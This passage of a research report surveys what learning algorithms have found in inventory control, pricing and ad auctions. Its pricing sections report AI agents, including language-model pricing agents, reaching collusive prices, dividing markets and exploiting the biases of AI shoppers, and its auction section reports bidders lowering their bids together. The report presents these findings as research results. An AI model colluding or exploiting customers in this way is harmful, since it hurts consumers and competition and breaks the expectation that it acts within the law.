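Xie and colleagues also criticize standard RL for producing orders that are hard to interpret. A company managing billions of RMB of stock has good reason to prefer orders its staff can understand. If other firms share that preference, unfamiliar strategies may be less common in deployed systems than in the research behind them.

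### When demand depends on other firms' orders

The assumption that the agent's orders don't affect demand works for a shop's customers, but less well further up a supply chain. The beer game, a classroom exercise, shows why. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each player sees their own stock and incoming orders, and deliveries take time.

Suppose each firm aims to hold four weeks' demand in stock, and customers start buying 12 cases a week instead of 10. The retailer's target rises from 40 cases to 48. It orders 12 cases to replace what it sold and 8 to reach the new target, so its order doubles from 10 to 20. If the wholesaler takes 20 as the new weekly demand, its target rises from 40 to 80, and it orders 60 cases, six times its previous order, after a 20% rise in retail sales.

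An agent acting as a wholesaler can't safely train on last year's orders, because the retailer would have ordered differently if earlier deliveries had been larger or faster. The other players respond to what the agent does, as they do in Diplomacy.

Alvo and colleagues report that an RL agent trained by Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues found near-optimal policies in a simplified version of the beer game and clearly beat simple rules in more complicated versions. The result in the simplified version is probably another rediscovery. Clark and Scarf showed in 1960 that an extension of the base-stock policy is optimal if one planner controls the whole chain and customers are willing to wait. Alvo and colleagues trained an agent to run such a chain with four locations, and its costs averaged 0.35% more than those of the best policy of this type.

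Chains of independent firms leave more room for new strategies, because each firm's best order depends on how the other firms behave. They are also harder to simulate. The Amazon and Alibaba trials each tested only one retailer's orders.

### Where the gains came from

Much of the improvement seems to come from using data in finer detail. DeepStock adjusts its targets to each product's promotions and trends, and Amazon's later policy benefited from a better model of deliveries. A human buyer would understand the reason for such adjustments but could not recalculate them for a million combinations of product and warehouse.

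Better forecasts probably explain only part of the learned policy's advantage. Alvo and colleagues tested this with sales records from Corporación Favorita, a large grocery retailer in Ecuador. They trained a neural network to forecast demand and gave its forecasts to several improved versions of the textbook rules. The learned policy still did better when unmet demand was lost, so the way it turned information into orders also helped. Researchers already expected base-stock policies to perform poorly in that setting.

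The evidence for novelty is much weaker. The Amazon and Alibaba trials include no order that planners first took for a mistake and later copied, but the researchers weren't looking for one. They measured stock, sales and stockouts, and did not ask specialists what they would have ordered. A learned policy might contain a useful new idea that nobody has noticed, spread across thousands of small differences in orders. These trials may also be unrepresentative, since Rawat finds that field applications of RL are rare and that few are adequately documented.

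Stock control has one of the best simulators in business, but the clearest findings so far are rediscoveries of known strategies. This suggests that a good simulator is not enough to make new strategies likely. The agents also had little freedom, because they could choose only how much to order.

The trials leave out some possible drawbacks as well. Amazon's policies managed each product separately, so the trials don't show what would happen if Amazon held 11% more stock of every product and its warehouses filled up. They also don't show whether suppliers would change their behaviour if they noticed that the retailer orders more from those who under-deliver. A supplier that can deliver only 75% of each order might have less reason to improve if the retailer responds by ordering more.

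A trial with three groups of products could separate some of these explanations. The first group would keep the old system, the second would use the old ordering rule with the new forecasts, and the third would use the learned policy. Specialists who don't know which policy produced each order could then examine the products where the second and third groups' orders differ most.

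## What have learning algorithms found in pricing?

Amazon could test its ordering policies on old demand because ordering more kettles doesn't change how many people want one. Changing the price affects demand and may also lead rivals to change their prices. If the rivals use learning agents too, each agent is part of the others' environment, as in Diplomacy. The best-known result about such agents is that they can learn to keep prices high without being told to.

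### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms whose similar products each cost $1 to make. In every round, the firms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices each. If each firm cared only about the current round, both would charge about $1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist selling both products would charge about $1.93. Prices above $1.47 are called supra-competitive.

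Each firm uses Q-learning, a simple form of RL that keeps a table of estimated values. The table has a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices the firms could have charged in the last round, and a column for each of the 15 prices the firm could charge next. After each round, the firm updates the one entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next row)

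The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far one round moves the estimate, and the discount factor δ (delta) is how much a dollar in the next round is worth now. In the main experiment, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Suppose an entry is 5.00, the firm earns 0.30, and the best value in the next row is 5.20. The entry then becomes 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04.

The agents start by choosing prices at random and gradually explore less. In the main experiment they still choose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, but only about 2% of the time after a million. They can't communicate, and they start with no information about demand.

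The researchers measured success with a profit-gain index:

profit gain = (achieved profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average profit gain in the main experiment was 85%, which means that if competitive profit were $100 and monopoly profit were $150, a firm would earn $142.50. The average stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

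To find out why neither agent undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging $1.78, the other agent cut its own price by about 13% in response. Prices then usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first agent's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

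Agents that could not gain from such a scheme priced more competitively. With a discount factor of 0.35, future losses matter little, and the profit gain fell to 16%. The coarse price list alone could account for about 12%. Agents with no memory of past prices can't punish anyone, and they also made only modest gains.

### When high prices can last

Suppose each firm earns 10 per round while both keep their prices high. A firm that undercuts earns 15 once, but its rival then competes hard and the firm earns 6 in every later round. High prices hold if

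10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. The firm compares a one-time gain of 5 with a loss of 4 in every later round.

Shorter punishments require more patience. One round is never enough here, because it costs a firm at most 4 and the price cut gains it 5. Two rounds are enough if 4δ + 4δ² ≥ 5, so δ must be at least about 0.72. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a firm that changes its prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999, so impatience is rarely the obstacle. Firms have more trouble learning that a rival will punish a price cut and later forgive it, because they can't legally discuss prices.

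Economists had described such punishment strategies decades before the experiment. James Friedman analysed permanent punishment in 1971, and Dilip Abreu described temporary "stick-and-carrot" punishments in 1986. Calvano and colleagues compare their agents' behaviour to Abreu's strategies, although the agents punish less harshly and return to high prices more gradually.

It was surprising that such simple programs learned to keep prices high unaided. In early laboratory experiments, people often kept prices high without communicating when there were two sellers, rarely with three, and almost never with four or more. Some later experiments found that three or four people can do about as well as the agents. By the standard used for games, the programs' behavior is a rediscovery. Competition authorities would reject this outcome, though the firms' owners would not.

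### Agents that shape their opponents

Calvano and colleagues' agents treat the rival as part of the environment. Opponent-shaping agents instead account for the opponent's learning. LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues presented in 2018, estimates how its behaviour will change the opponent's next learning step and tries to steer that step. The researchers tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the pricing example. Two ordinary learners ended up betraying each other, but two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

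M-FOS, by Chris Lu and colleagues (2022), treats the opponent's whole learning process as a game it can practise. Against simple learners, it found extortion. In the pricing example, an extorting firm might arrange to earn 3 above the punishment profit of 6 for every 1 its rival earns above 6. The rival still earns more by keeping its price high than by resisting.

Neither strategy was new. Tit-for-tat won computer tournaments around 1980, and William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion in 2012. As in stock control, theorists had already found most of what an agent could discover. But the agents showed that learning can reach strategies people had found by analysis, including some that are unpleasant to play against.

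### Would it happen in a real market?

With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' agents took about 850,000 rounds to settle on stable strategies. A seller that changed its prices every 15 minutes would need about 24 years to complete that many rounds. The researchers say that profits start to rise much earlier, and that firms would probably train their agents in simulation first.

They also warn that simulation may help less here than it did for AlphaGo, because different pairs of sellers may learn to coordinate differently. To test this, they paired each trained agent with one from a different training run, and the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that was still tens of thousands of rounds. DORA had similar trouble with human partners.

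Other critics point to the choice of algorithm. In simulations by John Asker and colleagues, short-sighted agents learned competitive prices if, after each round, they worked out what every price would have earned and updated its value. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude, and adds that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

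Firms might not choose the settings that keep prices low. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) analyses a simplified model in which each seller decides how much its agent explores. If one seller's agent never explores, the other seller loses money by letting its own agent explore, so both choose no exploration and prices stay above the competitive level. This result weakens the argument about exploration, but it doesn't show that firms would choose Q-learning.

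### Punishment or habit?

A more serious objection is that the agents may not have learned to punish at all. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in nearly the same setting. Prices were again high, and after a forced price cut they again fell and then recovered. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps the rival. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, much as it did after being undercut. The test isn't decisive, because punishing any departure from the usual price would produce the same response. But it suggests a simpler explanation, that the rival's price cut may just be part of the return to the usual pattern. In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point.

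Calvano and colleagues had considered this explanation. They noticed that after a small forced price cut, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again. That would be odd if prices were drifting back to a resting point, but it makes sense as punishment.

In the most damaging test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked whether undercutting pays. They froze one agent's policy and calculated the most profitable series of prices against it. Those prices earned on average 17.5% more than the other agent's learned policy. Both agents were already earning as much as they could against each other in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

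Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their pairs of agents were in equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could gain by changing its policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check considered only one price change at a time, after which the agent returned to its learned policy. Their own calculation allows the agent a completely new plan. An agent might lose by undercutting once but gain by undercutting repeatedly, if its rival never learned a good response to repeated undercutting.

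On this account, prices stay high because the agents stop exploring before they find a better plan. The researchers also paired each agent with a program that charges a high price until its rival undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents undercut the program.

Most of the pairs behind these numbers trained for a fixed 2 million rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained each pair until both agents' policies stopped changing. In five pairs trained that way, the best plan gained 10.4%. Finding that plan requires complete knowledge of the rival's policy, which real sellers don't have, so high prices could last even if a seller with that knowledge could profit by undercutting them. But a good reward-and-punishment strategy should make undercutting unprofitable, and these agents' policies did not. The agents seem to have rediscovered the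 high prices that theory predicts without fully learning the strategy meant to support them.

The difference matters for regulators. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the learned policies as punishment rules and aims to dismantle them. Dismantling them would help less if the high prices don't depend on punishment. Simulations by Karsten Hansen and colleagues also suggest that punishment may not be necessary, since algorithms that could not punish still reached supra-competitive prices.

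### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had price records for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018, but no list of which stations used the software. They inferred this from sudden changes in three habits:

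- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how large the changes were on average
- how quickly it responded when a rival changed its price

For each habit, a statistical test found the week with the sharpest break. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017, which fits the timing of the software's release.

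Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt it from the share of its brand's stations that already had, because a brand's decision to support the software should have little to do with any one station's manager.

Adoption raised margins by about 0.8 cents per litre (9%). Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change, which counts against the idea that margins rose simply because the software forecast demand better. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents (about 38%) if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The version that Assad and colleagues published in 2024 found the same pattern in areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

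Margins started to rise about a year after both stations had adopted, which is roughly what slow learning would produce. Stations in these pairs also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but not a price increase. The faster matching is partly a result of the method, which used response time to help identify adopters. The difference between cuts and increases is harder to explain that way, and looks more like deterrence than the simulated agents' behaviour does.

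The study can't show that the software learned any of this, since nobody outside the companies knew how it worked. Programmers could have written a rule to match every price cut. Assad and colleagues cite a model by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which competition between pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion. A station owner who knows that a rival will match any cut within minutes has little reason to make one. Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015, so matching was familiar before stations adopted the software.

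Later work on Amazon's marketplace gives a clearer example of people designing the strategy. The economist Leon Musolff found that automatic pricing at first led sellers to undercut one another. Some sellers then used "resetting" rules, which regularly raise the price to coax competitors into raising theirs. The resulting price cycles resemble ones economists had described long before, so neither the rules nor the cycles are good evidence of invention by a learning agent.

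### Language models as price setters

The objection about slow learning doesn't apply to large language models, because they don't start from random prices. Sara Fish and colleagues tested them in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they asked whether the models would reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and what would cause this. The models reached such prices within a few hundred rounds. Small changes to the wording of their instructions changed prices a lot, and their written reasoning suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

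The language-model result is weaker evidence of discovery than the Q-learning result. A strategy counts as rediscovered only if the learner found it unaided, and a language model was trained on a great deal of text about price wars, cartels and repeated games. If it avoids undercutting a rival, it may be applying textbook advice. Where the strategy came from makes little difference to a firm or a regulator, but the result is little evidence of whether the model could find something that isn't in any textbook.

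The high prices may also depend on the sellers being alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which firms with different discount factors find it harder to keep prices high. With the earlier payoffs, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep its price high, but a rival with a discount factor of 0.5 would undercut it, because the rival expects 21 from undercutting and 20 from cooperating.

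Some of the strategies go beyond setting prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and remembered earlier rounds. The firms divided the market by specialising in different products, without communicating directly. Cartels have long divided markets, and language-model agents have also formed cartels in business simulations.

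The same paper mentions a less familiar possibility, which a 2026 study calls "vertical tacit collusion". Online platforms and sellers independently learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Shops have long exploited human shoppers' biases, for example by putting expensive brands at eye level. But the biases of AI shoppers are new, so experts have had little time to work out how to exploit them. Learning agents may have a better chance of finding novel strategies in this setting than in a two-seller price war, although customers would regard many of those strategies as exploits.

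### Pricing without a rival in view

Many pricing systems look for the price or discount that will earn the most, given stock, season and recent sales, without trying to predict how rivals will respond. The table shows three field trials of RL in this kind of problem. The first two come from *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba. Rawat describes the third, at a Chinese budget hotel chain in 2015.

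| Trial | What the agent chose | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 luxury products in a sale | One of nine discounts, from 10% to 90% | 2,000 similar products priced by managers | About 38% more revenue per visitor |
| 1,000 everyday products | A price within the product's past range | 3,000 similar products priced by managers | Year-on-year growth in revenue per visitor about five times as large |
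| Five hotels in Shanghai | An average discount of 10%, 20% or 30% | A weighted mix of other Shanghai hotels | 11.8% more revenue per available room |

In the luxury sale, the managers cut many prices below cost and lost money overall, while the agent made a profit. The second result compares growth in revenue per visitor, not revenue itself, so it is less dramatic than it looks. If the managers raised revenue per visitor by 1 cent over the previous year, the agent raised it by about 5 cents.

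The managers in the second trial usually set a price at the start of the month and changed it only if sales disappointed them. The agent could change every price every day. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from tracking 1,000 products at once, which no team of managers could do. A fairer test of how well it chose prices would compare it with a simple rule that also updated prices daily.

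One decision in the luxury sale looks a little like a surprising move in a game. On day 26 of the trial, the agent priced the products at a loss, and revenue and profit per visitor were higher for the remaining days. But retailers have long used loss leaders, and a single episode can't show that the low prices caused the later improvement.

The hotel agent divided the 90 days before each night's stay into ten periods. In each period, it used the revenue earned per room so far to recommend an average discount. A conventional program then converted that discount into numbers of rooms for members, travel agencies and other groups. The chain wanted recommendations that managers could read as a table, and it adopted the system after the trial. The 11.8% gain was statistically significant, but its true size is uncertain because the trial included only five hotels.

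Airlines have used revenue-management software for decades, so a learning agent there has to beat a stronger existing policy. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports Delta's announcement that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. The announcement shows that a large airline is willing to try the technology, but not how much the technology earns or whether the fares it sets follow a new pattern.

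Bandit methods offer a simpler way to learn a price. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among several options, and balances using the best one so far against learning more about the others. One such method adds a bonus to prices that a shop has rarely tried, as in the earlier example of the $15 price. Kanishka Misra and colleagues (2019) designed a bandit algorithm that also uses the economic principle that demand doesn't rise when the price does. In a simulation based on a real pricing experiment, it raised profits by 43% during the month of testing and by 4% over a year. Most of the benefit came from showing fewer customers a bad price while the firm was still learning. The algorithm found the best price sooner, but it chose from a list of prices that people had written.

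### New schemes or better numbers?

None of these field trials documents a pricing scheme that managers had not already thought of. The agents chose better discounts, changed prices more often, or timed the changes better. People had already decided to hold a sale, set a daily price, or offer different discounts to different groups of guests.

This doesn't rule out novel strategies, since Libratus found its overbets on a fixed menu. The hotel agent chose among only three discounts in each of 110 situations, but that allows about 10^52 policies. One of them could contain a rule for timing discounts that no hotel manager would have recommended but, as in the inventory trials, the researchers did not ask specialists to look for one.

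The design of Alibaba's agent ruled out other inventions. The agent priced each product separately, so it could not have discovered that selling printers cheaply helps to sell ink. It also trained on past decisions by specialists and could not set a price outside the product's past range. Liu and colleagues suggest pricing products together as a future improvement. That would allow more new strategies, but it would multiply the number of combinations the agent would have to test on real customers.

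An agent would need an even wider range of actions to offer subscriptions, loyalty schemes or money-back guarantees, because each changes what the customer is buying as well as the price. A language-model agent could propose such an offer in words, but the agents in these field trials had no way to express one.

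## What have learning algorithms found in ad auctions?

When someone opens a shopping app, the platform often auctions the ad space on the screen in a fraction of a second. Many advertisers use auto-bidding, software that bids for them within a budget or cost target. One advertiser can enter thousands of auctions a day, so a bidding agent gets much more feedback than an agent that sets hotel discounts. But it has even fewer choices to make, because there is already a theoretical formula for the bid.

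### The best bid under a budget

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An advertiser with no budget limit should bid what the ad is worth to it, because a higher bid would win only extra ads that cost more than they are worth, and a lower bid would lose some worthwhile ads without reducing the price of the others.

An advertiser with a budget B wants the most valuable set of ads it can afford. If ad i is worth v_i and the highest rival bid is p_i, the problem is:

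maximise the sum of v_i over the ads it wins, while the sum of p_i over those ads is at most B

Suppose that each dollar of budget could buy μ (mu) dollars' worth of ads elsewhere. An ad is then worth winning only if v_i is greater than μ × p_i, which means that p_i is less than v_i / μ. The advertiser doesn't know p_i in advance, but it can still win exactly these ads by bidding:

bid = v_i / μ

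Here μ is the multiplier. Suppose three ads are worth 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, the highest rival bids are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.25, and the budget is 0.7.

| Multiplier | Bids | Ads won | Cost | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.60, 0.30 | All three | 0.95, over budget | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.67, 0.40, 0.20 | First and second | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.40, 0.24, 0.12 | Second | 0.20 | 0.6 |

With a multiplier of 1, the result depends on the order of the auctions. If the third ad is auctioned first, the advertiser spends 0.25 on it, can no longer afford the first ad, and gets a value of only 0.9.

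A multiplier of 1.5 spends the budget of 0.7 exactly and gets the most value possible. Value minus 1.5 times price is 0.25 for the first ad, 0.30 for the second and −0.075 for the third, so the total for any set of ads is at most 0.55. An affordable set costs at most 0.7, so its value is at most 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.6, which is the value of the first two ads together.

The formula leaves a learning algorithm very little to invent. An advertiser that knew every price in advance could calculate the multiplier, but a real one has to adjust it during the day, typically every half hour, so a day's strategy is about 48 numbers. A cost target adds a second number to each adjustment. The agent can discover a better spending schedule, but it can't treat two equally valuable ads differently within the same half hour. The formula also assumes that rivals won't respond, which excludes any strategy meant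 to influence them.

### From feedback control to whole-day plans

If a campaign has $1,000 for the day and has spent $700 by noon, a feedback controller raises the multiplier to slow the spending. It responds to the current gap between actual and target spending, the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing. It doesn't learn from past campaigns, so it can't take into account that this advertiser's customers mostly buy in the evening.

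With RL, bidding systems began to account for how each adjustment would affect the rest of the day. USCB, a system from 2021, learned to do this in a hand-built simulation of an ad platform. Offline RL learned from records of real campaigns instead, usually with some form of pessimism about choices that rarely appeared in them. In *Enhancing Generative Auto-Bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue that this training is unstable because each step's estimated value depends on the estimate for the next step, so errors spread.

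Generative planners avoid these chained estimates by learning from whole days of bidding and their results, then generating a day of bidding to match a requested result. DiffBid does this with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plan in small steps. Its users request slightly more than the best result on record, and a separate controller picks multipliers that keep the campaign close to the plan. The Decision Transformer instead generates actions one at a time. Both models imitate past campaigns, so they cannot check whether a plan for a record-breaking day would work.

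The newest systems add a language model. In *AIGB-R1* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a strategy before each bidding period, and a smaller model turns it into bidding parameters, because language models are too slow and too imprecise with numbers to set the bids themselves. The language model might produce a strategy that appears in no records, but the system could carry it out only by changing the same few parameters.

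### Gains in live campaigns

Mou and colleagues' system, AIGB-Pearl, adds a network that scores plans, and trains the planner to produce plans with higher scores. The network has learned only from recorded campaigns, so two constraints keep the planner from optimizing for scores that may be unreliable. One keeps its plans for ordinary results close to the recorded ones, and the other limits how much a plan can change when the requested result goes up.

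In a 19-day test with 6,000 advertisers on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, AIGB-Pearl produced 3.0% more sales value than DiffBid, 3.3% more than a Decision Transformer and 3.4% more than USCB, while spending stayed within 2%. Where advertisers set a target for their return on ad spending, AIGB-Pearl's gain over its predecessor was 5%.

The switch from USCB to DiffBid appears to have gained only about 0.4%. This estimate is rough because the tests used different groups of advertisers and may not be comparable, but it suggests that successive methods are finding small improvements to a schedule that was already good.

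The constraints also raised sales value in a separate eight-day test, by 1.1% for the one that keeps plans close to the records and by 1.8% for the limit on changes. Without them, some plans spent too much, left money unused or showed cumulative spending that fell over time. The weak point is probably the scorer, which picked the better of two plans outside its training data about 75% of the time. A planner that relied on it far from the records would therefore often be wrong. As with Diplodocus in Diplomacy, staying close to human practice improved the results, but here it also made surprising strategies less likely.

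A larger gain came from giving the agent more to control. *AHBid* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the phone maker OPPO that divides an advertiser's budget among pop-ups, feeds, video and search, and sets a cost target for each channel and time of day. In a two-week test in August 2025, it produced 13.6% more conversions (purchases or other results the advertiser wants) than an earlier RL system, with 2,360 campaigns and the same total budget on each side. It also spent more of that budget (93.5% against 89.7%), so conversions per unit of spending rose less, by about 9%.

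In offline tests, AHBid beat the best alternative by 8.4% on OPPO's four-channel data but by only 1.0% on AuctionNet, a public dataset without those channels. That fits the idea that algorithms have more to find when the action space is wider. But a human media buyer would also try to move money toward channels and hours with cheap, reliable clicks, and AHBid can do this for thousands of campaigns at once.

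### What the benchmarks leave out

AuctionNet is also a simulator, with records from 48 advertisers. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AuctionNet's standard test replaces one advertiser at a time and replays the others' recorded bids. An agent can learn to spend its budget well against those bids, but it can't learn how rivals would respond. The test assumes, as the inventory simulators do, that the agent's actions wouldn't change what was recorded. That assumption is less safe here because the rivals are often learning programs too.

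PlatformBid lets all 48 advertisers adapt at once. They can all use the same method, or half can use a new method while the other half keep an old one. This can reveal gains that come at other advertisers' expense. In one test where conversions were rare, advertisers using BidFlow, the researchers' own method, averaged 38 conversions, while the others averaged about 19.

When all the bidders could adapt, they sometimes lowered their bids together, which cut their costs and the platform's revenue. Yang and colleagues blocked this in the benchmark by adding a minimum price, set at 80% of the lowest winning cost in the original data. The platform would regard joint low bidding as an exploit, but it was also one of the few strategies in this research that went beyond pacing a budget.

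PlatformBid still takes its ad opportunities from recorded traffic, so bidders' actions can't change what shoppers want. It also has only 48 advertisers, while a real platform may have millions. In simulation, BidFlow scored 21% higher than a Decision Transformer on a measure that penalises missed cost targets. When the video company Kuaishou tested BidFlow for 13 days against its own heavily tuned Decision Transformer, the measure of conversions rose by 0.68%.

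### Why bidding records contain few surprises

Offline training is a particular problem for new advertisers because their records often come from cautious bidding, so the campaigns look alike and none did very well. In *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a planner that learns from such records and then retrains on its own plans improves at first, then gets stuck well below the best possible result.

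They explain this by treating a plan as a point in a space with D dimensions, at a distance d from the best plan. The planner takes a deliberate step and adds random noise of size σ (sigma) in every dimension. On average:

change in d² = −2d × (movement toward the best plan) + (length of the deliberate step)² + Dσ²

Suppose D is 768, d is 10, σ is 0.05 and the deliberate step has length 0.5. If the step points straight at the best plan, d² changes by −10 + 0.25 + 1.92, or about −7.8, so the planner gets closer. But beyond the recorded results, the planner has little information about which direction is best. On AuctionNet, the agreement between its direction and the best one fell to 0.11, where 1 is perfect. The step then moves the planner only 0.055 toward the best plan, and d² changes by −1.1 + 0.25 + 1.92, or about +1.1, so the planner ends up farther away.

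Yao and colleagues therefore reward plans for being unfamiliar as well as for their results. A second model learns to reconstruct familiar plans, and a plan it reconstructs badly counts as scarce. The scarcity score covers only things the bidder controls, such as past bids and remaining budget, so that unusual traffic doesn't make an ordinary strategy count as scarce. The planner then generates plans that should be both scarce and successful, and retrains on them along with its ordinary plans.

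The researchers kept only AuctionNet campaigns between the 10th and 30th percentiles of results, to imitate a new advertiser's records. The starting planner scored 65. Three rounds of retraining raised its score to 78 with the ordinary method and to 108 with the scarcity reward. After one round, adding random noise to the bids gave a score of 82, compared with 103 for the scarcity reward.

A planner of the same type scored 102 when trained on the full data. Much of the improvement may therefore be rediscovery, since the full data already contained better campaigns than the ones the agent saw. The last few points could come from something new, but nobody compared the scarce plans with what a specialist would have done. All of this was in simulation, and the researchers expect the method to help less as the planner approaches the best possible result. A company using it with real money would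 also have to pay for the scarce plans that fail.

### Bidders that settle on low bids

Many ad auctions now use a first-price rule, where the winner pays its own bid. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) compared this with a second-price rule, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, using two Q-learning bidders. Each bidder valued every ad at 1 and chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. If both cared only about the current auction, they would bid 0.95 under either rule. After a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price auctions.

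Suppose both bidders bid 0.30 in a first-price auction and win half the time, so each averages 0.35. One tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other stops winning, tries other bids and eventually also bids 0.35. Each now averages 0.325, less than the 0.35 it recorded when bidding 0.30, so both bids tend to drift back down. In a second-price auction, the winner's price doesn't depend on its own bid, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid to just above its rival's.

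These bidders keep no record of past auctions, so they can't punish a rival or agree to take turns, which in theory would be easier to sustain in second-price auctions. The low bids seem to be a side effect of how the bidders learn. They resemble the outcome of a bidding ring, which is an old idea, and are weaker evidence of a discovered strategy than the high prices in the simulations of competing sellers.

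In the simulations, a small rule change removed most of the effect: when bidders were told the lowest bid that would have won, bids rose to about 0.90. Google began giving bidders this information when it switched an ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019. A bidder can use it to work out what every bid would have earned. In the example, it can calculate that 0.30 would now earn nothing, so it stops drifting back to that bid.

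In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) objects that the result depends on the algorithm. He varied the auction rule, the number of bidders and the learning settings together. Among Q-learning bidders with fixed values, the auction rule made almost no difference on average, while the number of bidders mattered much more. When bidders instead paced their spending to fit a budget, as most deployed systems do, first-price auctions earned more than second-price ones.

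Budget pacing can also produce low bids without coordination. The advertiser in the three-ad example bids 0.67 for an ad worth 1.0 because its budget is small, and an outsider who saw only the bids might suspect collusion. Pacing could also partly explain the joint low bidding in PlatformBid.

Other learning programs compete much harder. In *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria* (2021), Graf, Zobernig and colleagues trained sellers in simulated auctions with a deep RL algorithm. With well-chosen settings, up to 99% of runs reached the competitive price. Banchio and Skrzypacz found low bids even when their bidders never stopped exploring, so a lack of exploration can't fully explain them. But they mostly tested two identical bidders, and low bids were harder to sustain with a third unless the bidders gave more weight to future profits.

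### When the agent writes the ad

An agent that writes ads has far more options than one that sets a multiplier. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to suggest new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser chooses up to five versions per ad, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that perform best.

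The training data came from advertisers who had tested several texts with the same picture and audience. A reward model learned from pairs of these texts to predict which one would get more clicks per view. Training then adjusted AdLlama to write texts that the reward model scored higher, with penalties for long texts and for moving too far from its starting model.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama, which was trained with reinforcement learning, or to a model that only imitated selected ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, or about 33 clicks per thousand views instead of 31. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Because both groups had an AI assistant, the trial measures the effect of adding reinforcement learning, not whether AdLlama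 writes better ads than people.

Some of the gain may come from the delivery system having more ads to choose from, since advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions. Suppose the click rates of an ad's versions have a standard deviation of 10% of their average, and the system always finds the best one. Going from four versions to five then raises the click rate by about 1.3%. On these assumptions, most of the 6.7% gain would have to come from the texts themselves.

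Better ad texts don't have to contain new ideas. AdLlama learned what works from ads that had already run, in a single round of offline training. Jiang and colleagues say that discovering new trends would take exploration, such as trying formats that the historical data don't contain. AdLlama may have learned which familiar appeals to use for which product, which would be valuable but not novel. To test this, researchers could give both groups the same number of versions, then ask copywriters whether any version used an approach they wouldn't have considered, without telling them which model wrote it.

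Clicks are also an imperfect measure of value. Meta used them because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. A misleading ad could attract two extra visitors per thousand views who buy nothing, and an advertiser who pays by the click would lose money on them. The researchers call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but the trial measured clicks, not sales. Advertisers could at least reject a misleading ad before anyone saw it, whereas nobody can review thousands of bids a day.

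## Has automated search found new methods in other business operations?

A Go program can test a move quickly and under the real rules, which may be the main reason such programs find new methods. If so, programs should also find new methods outside games, wherever they can check candidates quickly and the candidates that score well also do well in real use. Packing goods, scheduling computers and planning routes are good places to test this explanation, because the result of a plan is often easy to calculate.

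### Searching through programs

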